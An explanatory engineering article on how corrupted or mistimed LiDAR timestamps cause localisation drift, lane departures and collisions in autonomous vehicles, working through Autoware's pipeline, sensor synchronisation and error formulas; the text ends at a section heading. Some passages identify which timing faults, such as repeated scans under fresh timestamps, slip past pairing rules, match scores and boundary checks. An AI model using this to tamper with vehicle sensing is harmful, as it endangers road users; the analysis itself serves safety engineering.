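# How corrupted LiDAR timing causes localisation drift and collisions in autonomous vehicles

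## LiDAR scans, clocks and position estimates

LiDAR measures distance with laser light. A LiDAR sensor on a self-driving car sweeps its beams around the surroundings, usually about ten times a second, and each sweep produces a scan, which is a cloud of points with known positions relative to the sensor. Software then estimates the car's pose (its position and heading) by aligning the scan with a stored map or with earlier scans, a step called localisation. The planning software picks a path assuming this estimate is correct.

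Every pose estimate describes the vehicle at a particular moment. At 50 km/h a car moves about 1.4 m in a tenth of a second, so a position estimate that is a tenth of a second old is wrong by about that distance. The capture time is when the sensor made a measurement. The timestamp is the time recorded with the measurement, and the software treats it as the capture time. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) writes the capture time as u, the timestamp as t, and the error in the timestamp as |t − u|. This error is close to zero in a vehicle that is working normally. The software cannot read u, so it has to use t to sort, store and combine measurements.

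### One scan through the driving stack

A driving stack is the software that takes sensor data through localisation, perception and planning to control. Autoware is an open-source example that runs on ROS, the Robot Operating System, a framework in which separate programs exchange messages. Autoware's documentation is detailed enough to trace a single scan from the laser to the steering.

The scan starts as a stream of data packets, which a driver program decodes into a point cloud. Autoware's *Point cloud pre-processing design* specifies that the cloud's header should hold the capture time of its earliest point, and that each point should carry its offset from that time in nanoseconds. Adding the two gives the point's capture time. A full sweep takes 100 milliseconds (ms) or less.

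The separate times matter because the car moves during the sweep. Merriaux, Dupuis and colleagues (2017), in *LiDAR point clouds correction acquired from a moving car*, calculated the effect for a LiDAR turning ten times a second. At 50 km/h, the sensor moves 1.38 m during each sweep. If the car turns at 25 degrees per second, an object 50 m away appears to shift by 2.19 m in the same time. Motion compensation, or deskewing, removes this distortion. For each point, the software works out how far the car travelled and turned between that point's capture time and a common reference time, then adjusts the point's position accordingly. Merriaux and colleagues measured the motion with the car's wheel-speed sensors and gyroscope. Autoware uses the vehicle's speed together with the turning rate from an inertial measurement unit (IMU), a sensor that measures acceleration and rotation.

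In the same study, a roadside fence appeared twice in the map built from uncorrected data, and correction removed the duplicate. Yet consecutive uncorrected scans aligned with each other almost as well as corrected ones, because most of their points still agreed, so good agreement between two scans is weak evidence that either is right.

After motion compensation, Autoware filters out noise points. This step also drops the per-point times, so the header timestamp becomes the only record of when the scan happened. If the car has several LiDARs, another program merges their clouds into one. The cloud then goes to both localisation and perception. Localisation thins it out and aligns it with the map to estimate the pose. Perception removes the ground and detects vehicles, people and other objects in what remains. Planning combines the pose, the map and the detected objects into a path with a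 speed at each point, and control converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

Each of these programs uses the most recent output of the others without waiting for a new one. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a drone whose object detector runs at about 30 Hz (30 times a second), its mapping at 2 Hz, its planner at 10 Hz and its flight controller at 200 Hz. It is therefore normal for data to be somewhat old when a program uses it, and a stack works well when that age is small and the software has a correct value for it.

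### Sharing a clock over the network

A timestamp's accuracy depends on the clock that produced it, and a robot usually has several clocks. *Direct LiDAR-Inertial Odometry and Mapping* (2023) describes a system with three, one each in the LiDAR, the IMU and the computer. The system reconciles them in software. When the first packet arrives from a sensor, the computer records its own time c₀ and the sensor's time s₀. A later measurement with sensor time s then gets the timestamp c₀ + (s − s₀). This method is cheap and needs no special wiring, but any time the first packet spent in transit stays in every later timestamp as a constant error.

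Many vehicles and research platforms use the Precision Time Protocol (PTP) instead, in which devices correct their clocks by exchanging messages over the network. One clock leads and the others follow. Arnold (2013), in *Five Minute Facts About Packet Timing*, sets out the exchange. The leader sends a message at time t1 on its own clock, and the follower receives it at t2 on the follower's clock. The follower sends a reply at t3, and the leader receives it at t4. The leader passes its two readings on, and the follower computes how far its clock is ahead:

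offset = (t2 + t3 − t1 − t4) / 2

Suppose the follower's clock is 40 microseconds (millionths of a second) ahead and each message takes 10 microseconds to travel the cable. The leader sends a message at 100, and the follower's clock shows 150 when it arrives. The follower replies at 200 on its clock, which is 160 on the leader's, and the reply arrives at 170. The formula gives (150 + 200 − 100 − 170) / 2 = 40, the true offset. The travel time cancels out only if it is the same in both directions, which HEVS's *Standards/Ethernet PTP* lists among the protocol's boundary conditions. If the reply took 30 microseconds instead of 10, the formula would give 30, and the follower's clock would still be 10 microseconds ahead after correction. Arnold credits the protocol's accuracy to hardware timestamping, in which the network hardware itself records departure and arrival times, so software delays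 do not enter the calculation.

The IEEE 802.1 Working Group, which writes standards for computer networks, points to gPTP, a variant of PTP, as a way to synchronise clocks within a car. According to Texas Instruments (2025), gPTP first sets the follower's clock to the leader's, since each computer can start up at a different moment. It also corrects for the delay along the cable and for the slightly different rates at which the two clocks run.

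The legged robot used to record the *GrandTour* dataset (2026) has a satellite navigation receiver as its leading clock, and its LiDARs and computers synchronise to it over PTP. The wheeled robot in *i2Nav-Robot* (2025) also takes its time from satellites, and its LiDARs and cameras get timestamps accurate to microseconds. Its radar and wheel sensor have no synchronisation interface, so the computer timestamps their data on arrival, and those timestamps are later corrected by a fixed amount.

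Even with perfect clocks, an image's timestamp depends on which moment of the exposure it marks. *i2Nav-Robot* stamps its stereo images at the start of the exposure, while *GrandTour* stamps its images at the middle. For an 11 ms exposure, which some of the *GrandTour* cameras use, the two conventions differ by 5.5 ms.

### Pairing measurements by timestamp

Sensors run at different rates, and a camera image rarely coincides with a LiDAR scan, so software that combines their data has to match the measurements. Under a common rule, which Shahriar and colleagues formalise, the software keeps a short queue of recent messages from each sensor and pairs each image with the scan whose timestamp is nearest, provided the difference is within a set tolerance. For example, if the tolerance is 50 ms and the scans are stamped 100, 200 and 300 ms, it pairs an image stamped 210 ms with the scan stamped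 200 ms.

ROS's *Message Filters* offers three ways to match sensor messages by timestamp. One requires identical timestamps, another accepts timestamps within a tolerance, and the third searches adaptively for the best match. All three use only the timestamp in the message header, so a scan with a suitable timestamp is accepted regardless of its contents. A matched pair can therefore have timestamps 10 ms apart even if the measurements were captured much further apart in time.

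When a message has no timestamp, ROS can substitute the current time on the receiving computer. The guidance in ROS's *message_filters package* is to avoid this where possible, "since the delays are unpredictable". However, *Open-Source LiDAR Time Synchronization System by Mimicking GNSS-clock* (2021) describes stamping on arrival as the usual way to timestamp sensor data in ROS.

Autoware applies the same principle when it merges scans from several LiDARs. *concatenate_and_time_synchronize_node* gives the example of a car whose left, right and top sensors stamp their scans at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.09 seconds. The program subtracts known offsets of 0, 0.04 and 0.08 seconds, which gives all three scans the same reference time, and groups them. It allows some tolerance because a spinning sensor's timing is never perfectly regular; in one documented case the irregularity reached 8 ms. When a timer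 runs out, after 0.1 seconds by default, the program merges the scans that have arrived and reports an error if any are missing. The merged cloud takes the earliest timestamp in the group.

### Odometry, SLAM and map matching

Localisation with a LiDAR comes in three main forms, and a bad scan has different consequences in each.

LiDAR odometry estimates how far the vehicle has moved between scans and adds up the movements. *Direct LiDAR-Inertial Odometry* (Chen, Nemiroff and Lopez, 2022) describes a system that also integrates readings from an IMU to get a rough path of the robot during each scan. The system uses each point's timestamp to find where on that path the sensor was, and moves the point to match. It then aligns the corrected scan with a nearby part of the map it has built so far. It uses the result to update its estimates of pose, velocity and sensor bias, which become the starting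 values for the next scan. An error in one scan's estimates can therefore carry into the next, and the pose error that accumulates this way is called drift.

Simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) builds a map while estimating the vehicle's pose in it. The boundary between SLAM and odometry is loose. Chen and colleagues, for example, call their system odometry, though it also produces a map. Many SLAM systems add loop closure. When the vehicle returns to a place it has already mapped, the software recognises the place, measures how far the estimate has drifted and spreads the correction over the whole path. A car that never revisits a street gets no such correction, and Merriaux and colleagues warn that drift becomes large over big areas.

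Map matching aligns each scan with a map made beforehand, often with SLAM. Because the map stays fixed, small errors need not add up from scan to scan, and a good scan can correct the error from a bad one if the estimate has not strayed too far. Autoware's *Localization component design* gives the method's error as about 10 cm in well-structured surroundings, such as a city, but warns that it can become unstable on highways, in tunnels, in snow and where buildings have been built or demolished since the map was made.

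### Autoware's default localisation

Autoware uses map matching by default. Its scan matcher applies the normal distributions transform (NDT), which divides the map into cells and summarises the points in each cell with a bell-shaped distribution. It then searches for the pose at which the new scan best fits those distributions. The search needs a starting pose. ROS Index's *autoware_ndt_scan_matcher package* lists a point cloud and an initial pose as the matcher's main inputs, and an estimated pose as its main output.

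A second program, the gyro odometer, combines the vehicle's speed with the rotation rate from the IMU. An extended Kalman filter then fuses its output with the matcher's. A Kalman filter alternates between two steps. In the prediction step it moves the last estimate forward using a model of the vehicle's motion. In the update step it corrects the prediction with a new measurement. Autoware writes the correction in the standard form:

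new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − predicted measurement)

The gain K depends on how uncertain the prediction is compared with the measurement. If the filter predicts that the car is 100.0 m along a street, the matcher reports 100.6 m and K is 0.5, the new estimate is 100.3 m. The filter also uses timestamps to allow for measurements that arrive late, according to ROS Index's *autoware_ekf_localizer package*.

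The filter runs at 50 Hz by default, so with a 10 Hz LiDAR it produces about five pose estimates per scan. Between scans, the estimate depends on the motion model and the motion sensors. According to Autoware's *Localization*, the result goes to planning, control and perception, and back to the scan matcher as the starting point for its next search. This speeds up the search when both the filter and the matcher are right, but because the matcher also corrects the filter, an error in either can reach the other. Autoware requires correct and exact timestamps for the whole localisation component and warns that poses can otherwise be inaccurate or unstable.

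### Four timing faults

People often use "latency" or "desynchronisation" to describe several faults that behave differently. A clock offset is a steady difference between two devices' clocks. Delay is the time between capturing a measurement and using it. Jitter is irregular variation in the delay or in the interval between measurements. A stale scan is an old scan that the software treats as current.

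The timeline below shows three consecutive scans from a LiDAR that sweeps every 100 ms. All times are in milliseconds. In the healthy case, the software uses each scan 30 ms after capture.

| Case | Capture times | Timestamps | Times of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0, 100, 200 | 0, 100, 200 | 30, 130, 230 |
| Clock offset | 0, 100, 200 | 20, 120, 220 | 30, 130, 230 |
| Delay | 0, 100, 200 | 0, 100, 200 | 150, 250, 350 |
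| Jitter | 0, 100, 200 | 0, 100, 200 | 30, 175, 235 |
| Stale scan | 0, 100, 100 | 0, 100, 200 | 30, 130, 230 |

With the clock offset, the scans arrive on time but every timestamp is 20 ms too late. The software treats data that are 30 ms old as only 10 ms old, and it compares each scan with the wrong moment in the IMU's record.

In the delay case, every timestamp is correct but the data arrive late. At 250 ms, the software has only just begun using a scan taken at 100 ms. It can subtract the timestamp from the current time to get the scan's true age, 150 ms, and correct for the delay. If it instead treats the newest scan as current, the delay goes uncorrected.

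The jitter row has delays of 30, 75 and 35 ms, so a single correction can't fix all three as it could a constant delay. Jitter in the spacing appears instead as uneven intervals between timestamps. For example, Autoware's documentation lists timestamps from a nominal 100 ms cycle that are actually 100.7 and 98.4 ms apart.

The error in the last row is the hardest to notice. The third message repeats the scan from 100 ms under a timestamp of 200 ms, so the scan appears to be 30 ms old when it is actually 130 ms old. Because the timestamps are perfectly regular, the scan passes the pairing rules above. This can happen without tampering if a program timestamps data on arrival, because the timestamp then doesn't reflect the time a scan spent waiting in a queue.

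### Measuring the error of a trajectory

Researchers measure the damage from a timing fault by comparing the estimated path with a more accurate reference. The two standard measures can give conflicting results.

Absolute trajectory error (ATE) measures how far the estimated positions lie from the true ones. For N poses with true positions pᵢ and estimated positions p̂ᵢ:

ATE = √[ (1/N) Σ ‖p̂ᵢ − pᵢ‖² ]

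Relative pose error (RPE) compares movements. Let Qᵢ be the true pose at step i and Pᵢ the estimated one, each written as a matrix that combines position and heading. The error in the movement from one pose to the next is

Eᵢ = (Qᵢ⁻¹ Qᵢ₊₁)⁻¹ (Pᵢ⁻¹ Pᵢ₊₁)

and the translational RPE over the N − 1 movements is

RPE = √[ (1/(N − 1)) Σ ‖trans(Eᵢ)‖² ]

where trans(Eᵢ) is the part of the error that concerns position. On a straight road with the correct heading, this is just the difference between the estimated and true distance travelled in each step.

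Suppose a car's true positions along such a road are 0, 10 and 20 m. Estimate A puts it at 1, 11 and 21 m. Each position is 1 m wrong, so the ATE is 1 m, but both steps have the right length, so the RPE is zero. Estimate B puts it at 0, 10.5 and 21 m. The position errors are 0, 0.5 and 1 m, so the ATE is √(1.25/3), or about 0.65 m. Each step is 0.5 m too long, so the RPE is 0.5 m. Estimate A therefore has the larger ATE but the smaller RPE.

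The same reversal occurs in real data. In *Boxi*, Frey, Tuna and colleagues (2025) drove a legged robot through seven environments and tracked it with a surveying instrument. An estimator that relied on the robot's leg joints and an IMU had an average relative error of 0.015 m, slightly lower than the 0.02 m of a LiDAR-based estimator. Its absolute error was far higher, 0.49 m against 0.03 m, because its small errors added up. Absolute error is usually more informative for a car that has to stay clear of a mapped curb.

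A SLAM system chooses its own origin, so researchers usually shift and rotate its path to fit the reference before they compute the ATE. In the example above, this would reduce A's error to zero and B's to 0.41 m. When a car uses a stored map, its path and the reference already share coordinates, and aligning them would hide the constant error that matters. The ATE also averages over all poses, so a car whose position is 2 m wrong for one pose in a hundred and exact for the rest has an ATE of only 0.2 m.

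### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

A pose error affects driving only if the car acts on it, and many experiments do not test that step. In an open-loop test, the software processes recorded data, so the car's route stays the same even if the pose estimate strays a metre to the left. Such a test is repeatable and can measure ATE and RPE well, but it cannot produce a collision.

In a closed-loop test, the software drives a simulated or real vehicle. Gammelli and colleagues describe autonomy as a cycle in which a robot's actions influence its next observations. A wrong pose estimate leads to a wrong steering command, which changes where the car takes its next scan. This feedback can correct the error or make it worse, but neither effect appears when the software runs on a recording. Shahriar and colleagues tested both on public driving datasets and in closed loop, using Autoware in a simulator.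 Closed-loop testing is unrelated to loop closure in SLAM.

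## How a timing error becomes a wrong path

A timing error shifts the estimated pose, the steering responds to the shifted pose, and the car leaves its planned path. Each step follows simple geometry, so a few formulas are enough to estimate the size of the error at every stage.

### Speed multiplied by time

Software that combines a scan with the car's motion has to look up where the car was when the LiDAR took the scan. Luo and Suh, in *WIP*, a work-in-progress paper on robotic vehicles, derive what happens when the lookup uses the wrong moment. Suppose the software has recorded position x₁ at time t₁ and position x₂ at time t₂. For a scan stamped t, somewhere between the two, it takes a point on the straight line joining them:

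x(t) = [x₁(t₂ − t) + x₂(t − t₁)] / (t₂ − t₁)

If the timestamp is wrong by Δt, the result slides along that line by Δt × (x₂ − x₁)/(t₂ − t₁). The fraction is the car's speed v, so

position error = v × Δt

At 10 m/s (36 km/h), a timing error of 100 ms gives a position error of 1 m. At 130 km/h, the same timing error gives a position error of 3.6 m.

The direction of the error depends on whether the software starts from the car's recorded position or the wall's mapped position. Suppose a car moving at 10 m/s is at 0 m when it scans a wall 30 m ahead, but the scan is timestamped 100 ms late, when the car has reached 1 m. If the software takes the car's position from its motion record, it looks up 1 m and places the wall at 31 m, 1 m too far away. If it takes the wall's position from a map, it correctly calculates that the car was at 0 m but assigns that position to the later time, so the estimated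 pose is 1 m behind the car.

A delay that the software ignores also makes the estimated pose lag behind the car. If the software corrects for a delay Δt, the remaining error comes from any change of speed during that time and equals ½aΔt² for an acceleration a. For a car braking at 4 m/s² from 10 m/s, a corrected delay of 100 ms leaves an error of 2 cm, while a timestamp that is wrong by 100 ms causes an error of about 1 m.

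The formula describes a single estimate at steady speed, and it can become inaccurate once a vehicle acts on its estimates. When Luo and Suh measured a simulated robot's path deviations, these jumped at the longest delay instead of rising in proportion to the delay.

### Turning

A car that turns at a rate ω during the timing error also gets a wrong heading:

heading error = ω × Δt

If a car is turning at 20 degrees per second, a timing error of 100 ms rotates the scan by 2 degrees. This displaces every point, distant ones the most. A point at distance r shifts by about r × ω × Δt, where ω is the turn rate in radians per second and Δt is the timing error in seconds. Two degrees is 0.035 radians, so a point 5 m away shifts by 0.17 m and a point 30 m away by about 1 m. The same formula gives the shift of roughly 2.2 m that Merriaux and colleagues calculated for an object 50 m from a turning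 car.

The rotation formula does not include speed, so a car turning a tight corner slowly can have a larger error from turning than from moving forward. For a point straight ahead, forward movement causes a lengthwise shift and rotation causes a sideways one. If a car is moving at 10 m/s and turning at 20 degrees per second, a 100 ms timing error shifts a point that is 30 m ahead by 1 m lengthwise and 1.05 m sideways, for a total of √(1² + 1.05²), or 1.45 m.

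On a straight road, a pose that is 1 m too far back is still in the correct lane, but a heading error takes the car out of its lane. At 10 m/s, a car driving 2 degrees off the correct heading moves 0.35 m sideways every second.

### Fixed errors and drift

If a car travels at a steady 10 m/s and matches its scans to a stored map, but every timestamp is 100 ms late, each scan produces a new pose 1 m behind the car. The error doesn't grow. It equals the car's speed multiplied by the delay, so it disappears when the car stops.

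In odometry and SLAM, where each estimate builds on earlier ones, the same fault can cause drift, partly through bad motion compensation. *SLICT* (Nguyen, Duberg and colleagues, 2022) interpolates between the two IMU-based poses on either side of each laser point's timestamp, and a shifted timestamp selects the wrong pair. This makes little difference unless the car's speed or turning rate changes, because otherwise the car moves in the same way during every short interval. If the car starts to turn at 20 degrees per second halfway through a sweep, and the software reads the IMU record 50 ms too early, it treats the second half of the sweep as straight driving. The last points of the sweep end up 1 degree out of place, or about half a metre at 30 m. This bends the scan, so no single pose fits all of it.

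Motion compensation can go wrong in this way even with perfect timestamps. Henawy, Li and colleagues point out in *Piecewise Linear De-skewing for LiDAR Inertial Odometry* (2021) that many methods assume uniform motion during a sweep, which is false if the sensor goes straight and then turns. Their method uses every IMU reading between a point and the reference time. On indoor recordings, their underlying motion model reduced position error by 26% and 8% in two fast sequences and increased it slightly in two slow ones. A vehicle depends more on good motion compensation, and therefore on good timing, when it manoeuvres faster.

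When a scan is repeated, odometry aligns it with an identical copy, and the best fit is no movement. If the car is travelling at 10 m/s with a 10 Hz LiDAR, its estimated path falls 1 m short. The next genuine scan shows the surroundings from 2 m beyond where the repeated scan was taken. If the alignment finds the full 2 m, it corrects the error; if it fails, the estimated path remains too short. An estimator that also uses an IMU has conflicting measurements, because the IMU indicates movement and the scans indicate none. It may reconcile them by changing its estimate of the car's velocity or of the IMU's bias, and the next prediction then starts from wrong values.

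Scan matching depends heavily on its starting guess because it searches locally, pairing each point with nearby surfaces in the map or the earlier scan. If the guess is 2 m off, points on one pillar of a colonnade may lie closest to the next pillar, and the search can settle on a wrong pose that fits well. At speed v and turn rate ω, a timing error of Δt worsens the guess by v × Δt in position and ω × Δt in heading, so this failure is most likely in fast driving and sharp turns.

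The error becomes hardest to remove once the software adds a misplaced scan to its own map. The system of Nguyen and colleagues stores a new scan when its estimated pose is far enough from the poses of the scans already stored. If that pose is wrong, the system puts the walls in the scan in the wrong place on the map and aligns later scans with them. Nguyen and colleagues also explain that many systems save computation by matching only against a local map of recent scans, which allows the estimate to drift. Their system keeps a global map, so it can match a new scan to features recorded at the very beginning.

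### How a stored map limits drift, and when it stops

*Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (Saleh, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) describes matching LiDAR data to a high-definition map as an absolute positioning method, which can correct the drift of relative methods such as wheel odometry and inertial sensing. Each good match removes the error that has built up since the last one.

That protection lasts only while the matcher starts close enough to the right answer. Tanaka, Nomoto and colleagues (2025), in *WIP*, analysed the NDT matcher described above. It looks for map cells near each scan point and ignores any point that has none. Each search starts from the last pose estimate, so a large error puts the next search in the wrong place. Tanaka and colleagues conclude that the matcher then cannot recover, even when the original cause has gone.

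Researchers tested how large the pose error could become in a simulator running Autoware by displacing part of the LiDAR point cloud while the car was stationary. Autoware rejects a pose if the match between scan and map scores too low. In four simulated scenes, the pose error reached between 8.7 and 23.9 m before the score fell below that threshold. When the software also used IMU and speed data, the maximum error was between 7.0 and 12.3 m. The researchers altered the points but not their timing, so these distances are weak evidence of what a late scan would do. However, the error persists through the same mechanism in both cases, because that mechanism depends on the starting pose and not on how the pose became wrong.

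A match score also protects poorly against a stale scan, because the scan fits the map very well at the pose where the car captured it. Even when the score rejects bad matches, the filter has to continue on speed and IMU data alone, and the estimate begins to drift again.

### What the steering does with a wrong pose

A steering controller compares the estimated pose with the planned path and turns the wheels to reduce the difference. *Localization and Perception for Control of a Low Speed Autonomous Shuttle* (2024) gives the calculation used on a campus shuttle, which takes its position and heading from SLAM or satellite navigation:

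y = h + l × sin(Δψ)

Here h is the car's sideways distance from the path, Δψ is the angle between the car's heading and the path, and l is a preview distance. The result y is roughly how far off the path the car will be after another l metres, and the controller steers to bring it to zero. Using y instead of h alone reduces both oscillation and the offset that remains once the car has settled.

Now suppose the estimated position is always a distance e too far to the left. Measure offsets as positive to the left, so that a car with true offset h has an estimated offset of h + e. For simplicity, let the controller move the car sideways at a speed proportional to the estimated offset, with a constant k:

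dh/dt = −k(h + e)

If the car starts in the centre of its lane, the solution is

h(t) = −e × [1 − exp(−kt)]

The true offset h approaches −e, and the estimated offset h + e approaches zero. With e = 0.5 m and k = 0.5 per second, the car is 0.32 m to the right of the centre after 2 seconds and 0.48 m after 6 seconds. It settles half a metre to the right, while its estimated position is on the path. A larger k makes the controller more responsive, but the car then reaches the same wrong position sooner.

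Checks that use the same pose miss the same error. Autoware's *Lane Departure Checker* compares the estimated pose with the planned trajectory sideways, lengthwise and in heading, and in this example all three comparisons would show agreement. The checker also enlarges the car's outline according to the uncertainty of the pose. This helps if the localisation software reports a large uncertainty, but a filter is unlikely to do so when its measurements are consistent and their timestamps are consistently wrong. On a straight road, a timing error mainly shifts the pose lengthwise, so a lasting sideways error usually arises indirectly, from drift or a bad match.

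A pure delay has a different effect, because the controller eventually receives the correct offset but acts on it late. If the pose is τ seconds old and the car is travelling at an angle Δψ to the path, the car has since moved sideways by about vτ × sin(Δψ). The controller therefore works with the older offset, h − vτ × sin(Δψ), and its calculation becomes

y ≈ h + (l − vτ) × sin(Δψ)

A delay τ at speed v effectively shortens the preview distance by vτ. At 10 m/s, a delay of 100 ms reduces a 5 m preview to 4 m, and a delay of 400 ms reduces it to 1 m. The preview term straightens the car as it nears the path. When that term is weak, the car crosses the path at an angle, steers back and crosses it again. The vτ approximation ignores any change of heading during the delay. Such changes make the weaving worse, so a real controller becomes unstable before its effective preview reaches zero.

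How far the car strays also depends on how long the wrong steering lasts. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, derive this for a simulated car steered by a neural network with a camera. They use the bicycle model, which reduces the car to one front and one rear wheel. A constant steering error Δδ turns the car steadily away from its lane, and after T seconds the sideways offset is

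offset = v²T² × Δδ / (2L)

where L is the distance between the axles and Δδ is in radians. For a car with L = 3 m at 10 m/s, a steering error of 1 degree produces an offset of 3 mm after a tenth of a second, 0.29 m after 1 second and 1.16 m after 2 seconds. One bad scan can thus have almost no visible effect, while a small error that persists for two seconds can take the car out of its lane.

### A right-angle turn begun 1 m late

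Turns convert a lengthwise error into a sideways one. If a car approaches a junction at 5 m/s with an uncorrected delay of 200 ms, its estimated pose is 1 m behind its true position, so it begins to turn 1 m late. If it then steers exactly as planned, it follows the planned arc shifted 1 m forward in its original direction of travel.

After the car has turned through an angle θ, the part of this shift that lies sideways to the car is

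sideways error = 1 m × sin θ

The error is zero at the start of the turn, 0.71 m at 45 degrees and 1 m at 90 degrees. A 1.85 m wide car in the centre of a 3.3 m lane has 0.73 m to spare on each side. By this simple calculation, the car starts to leave its lane about halfway through the turn and is 0.27 m over the line by the end.

A late turn takes the car towards the outside of the bend. Where traffic drives on the right, this means towards oncoming traffic in a right turn and towards the far curb in a left turn. A car that turns too early, because its estimated pose is ahead of its true position, cuts the inside of the bend.

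The 1 m figure is the offset before feedback corrects it. Once the car is on the new road, the offset is sideways to the path, so it appears in the pose 200 ms later and the controller steers back. With the simple controller above and k = 0.5 per second, the offset falls from 1 m to about 0.4 m in 2 seconds, as the car travels 10 m, so the danger is greatest around the exit of the turn. A real controller begins correcting during the turn, so the peak offset would be below 1 m.

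Tanaka and colleagues saw this error cause early turns in closed-loop simulation, on roads with left-hand traffic. When displaced LiDAR points put the pose 4.9 m ahead of the car, the car turned right too soon and entered the opposing lane. In a left turn, an error of 6.4 m took it onto the sidewalk. The car made the right turn at 8 to 10 km/h, so a timing error would have to be about 2 seconds to displace the pose by 4.9 m directly. A smaller timing error could displace it that far only by causing drift or failed matching.

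### Two routes to a collision

A wrong pose can cause a collision because the software misjudges where the car is relative to the road. Autoware keeps lanes and road edges in a vector map, a file of lines and labels separate from the point cloud it uses for scan matching. Autoware's *Vector Map creation requirement specifications* require this map for planning routes and for predicting the movements of vehicles and pedestrians. The software uses the estimated pose to place the car on the map. If that estimate is 0.6 m too far to the left, the real right-hand curb is 0.6 m closer than the software calculates.

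Autoware's *Boundary Departure Prevention Module*, an experimental part of the planner, is meant to handle this case. According to its documentation, localisation errors can lead the car across a curb or road edge "even when the planned path appears valid". The path and the curb are both lines on the same map, so the distance between them is correct, but the car's estimated position relative to both is wrong. If the planned path leaves 0.5 m between the car's side and the curb, the software still calculates 0.5 m when the wheels are touching the curb.

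The height of the obstacle largely determines whether the sensors can reveal the mistake. Before detecting obstacles, Autoware removes LiDAR points that belong to the ground. By default, its height test counts a point as an obstacle only if it is at least 20 cm above the estimated ground, but many curbs are only 10 to 15 cm high. The filter also tests for slope, which may pick out some of these curbs, but it can still remove a low curb along with the road surface. The map is then the planner's only source of information about the curb.

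A mapped line also needs the right label to be checked. Autoware's *Boundary Departure Checker* extracts lines marked as road borders from the vector map and compares them with the car's predicted outline. It treats overlap with any other type of line as safe unless a developer adds that type. According to Autoware, another planning function, which widens the drivable area, avoids only lines marked as road borders or curbstones by default. The checker enlarges the car's outline to allow for localisation error, but its default margins are 1 m lengthwise and only 1 cm sideways.

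A car can detect taller obstacles even when its pose is wrong, because the LiDAR measures their distance from the car directly. In the left turn that Tanaka and colleagues simulated, the car had already driven onto the sidewalk when it detected a guardrail and vegetation. It stopped before hitting them, although its pose was still wrong by more than 6 m.

Stale scans can lead to a collision even if the car's pose estimate is perfect, because they misplace or omit other road users. The error in another vehicle's relative position is its relative speed multiplied by the age of the scan. If two cars approach each other at 15 m/s each, a scan that is 100 ms old misplaces the other car by 3 m. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s moves only 15 cm in that time, but one who steps out from behind a van after the capture is missing from the scan. Stale scans also delay the car's reaction. At 10 m/s, each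 additional 100 ms of age reduces the distance available for braking by 1 m.

A repeated scan with a new timestamp can also give false speeds. Suppose a parked car is 30 m ahead when the LiDAR captures the scan. The driving car moves forward 1 m in the next 100 ms, but the repeated scan still shows the parked car 30 m ahead. Software that combines this scan with the new pose places the parked car 1 m further down the road. The parked car then appears to be driving away at 10 m/s, so a planner could wrongly expect the gap to remain open.

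The two routes can overlap. The software uses mapped lanes to predict where other vehicles will go, so a sideways pose error can put a correctly detected vehicle in the wrong lane and produce a wrong prediction. The two routes still need different tests, because comparing estimated and true poses can reveal a misplaced road but not whether the detected objects were out of date.

### How much error a lane allows

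The simplest limit on sideways error comes from the width of the lane. A car in the centre has (lane width − car width)/2 to spare on each side. Ghalan and colleagues calculated this as 0.668 m for a Tesla Model 3, which is 2.164 m wide with its mirrors, in a 3.5 m lane. *LSM* (2024), which proposes a safety measure for lane detection, is stricter and treats the safety distance as lost once the sideways error exceeds 80% of the tolerable deviation. That threshold would be 0.53 m if the whole 0.668 m counted as tolerable.

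Reid, Houts and colleagues (2019), in *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles*, worked out more detailed limits for American roads. Their alert limit is the largest error that still guarantees that the car is inside its lane. They began with a target of one failure in 100 million hours of operation, then calculated the largest box that fits inside the lane. Curves reduce the width of the box, because the corners of a long vehicle reach further out than its middle. For a lane of width w with a bend of radius r, a box of length b has a maximum width of

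√[(r + w/2)² − (b/2)²] + w/2 − r

On a freeway with w = 3.6 m and r = 150 m, Reid and colleagues allowed 1.5 m of lengthwise error at each end of a 5.8 m vehicle, so b is 8.8 m and the box is 3.54 m wide. Subtracting the vehicle's width of 2.1 m and halving the remainder gives 0.72 m on each side. A heading error of 1.5 degrees uses up another 0.15 m of this, which leaves 0.57 m for sideways position error. Their final limits for two sizes of vehicle are:

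| Road | Vehicle | Sideways | Lengthwise | Heading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Mid-size car | 0.72 m | 1.40 m | 1.5° |
| Freeway | Largest passenger vehicle | 0.57 m | 1.40 m | 1.5° |
| Local street | Mid-size car | 0.44 m | 0.44 m | 0.5° |
| Local street | Largest passenger vehicle | 0.29 m | 0.29 m | 0.5° |

Typical errors must be much smaller than these limits so that the rare large ones stay within them. Assuming a bell-shaped distribution of errors, Reid and colleagues require 95% of them to be below about a third of each limit, or 0.10 m sideways for the largest vehicles on local streets. *Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) gives a similar figure of 0.08 m for lane keeping on local roads, with the map's own errors included in the budget. Saleh and colleagues still cite the freeway figure of 0.72 m in their 2026 survey.

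Dividing these limits by the car's speed or rotation rate converts them into time. On a local street at 50 km/h, a mid-size car covers the lengthwise limit of 0.44 m in 32 ms. Turning at 20 degrees per second, it reaches the heading limit of 0.5 degrees in 25 ms. On a freeway at 130 km/h, it covers the lengthwise limit of 1.40 m in 39 ms. An uncorrected timing error of 100 ms, the duration of one LiDAR sweep, exceeds all three times. Because a car can reach these limits so quickly, Reid and colleagues recommend updating the pose at least 100 times a second, with an IMU filling the gaps between LiDAR scans.

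A localisation system continuously estimates its own maximum error, which Reid and colleagues call the protection level, and the car can stop driving itself if this estimate exceeds the alert limit. The most dangerous case in their framework is when the true error exceeds the alert limit but the protection level does not. The system then supplies "hazardous misleading information". An undetected timestamp error can cause this because the system uses the same timestamps to calculate the protection level.

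Exceeding an alert limit does not mean that the car will crash. Reid and colleagues assume one fatal crash for every hundred failures, and consider even that cautious. *LSM* likewise avoids penalising a single wrong point, since later software can filter it out. *Operational requirements for localization in autonomous vehicles* (2023) proposes that the tolerable error should depend on the type of road, the boundary that the car would cross and the gap between vehicles in the next lane, rather than being the same everywhere. On a highway, for example, it would allow more error towards the outer edge of the road than towards a lane with traffic.

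## LiDAR and motion sensors with mismatched clocks

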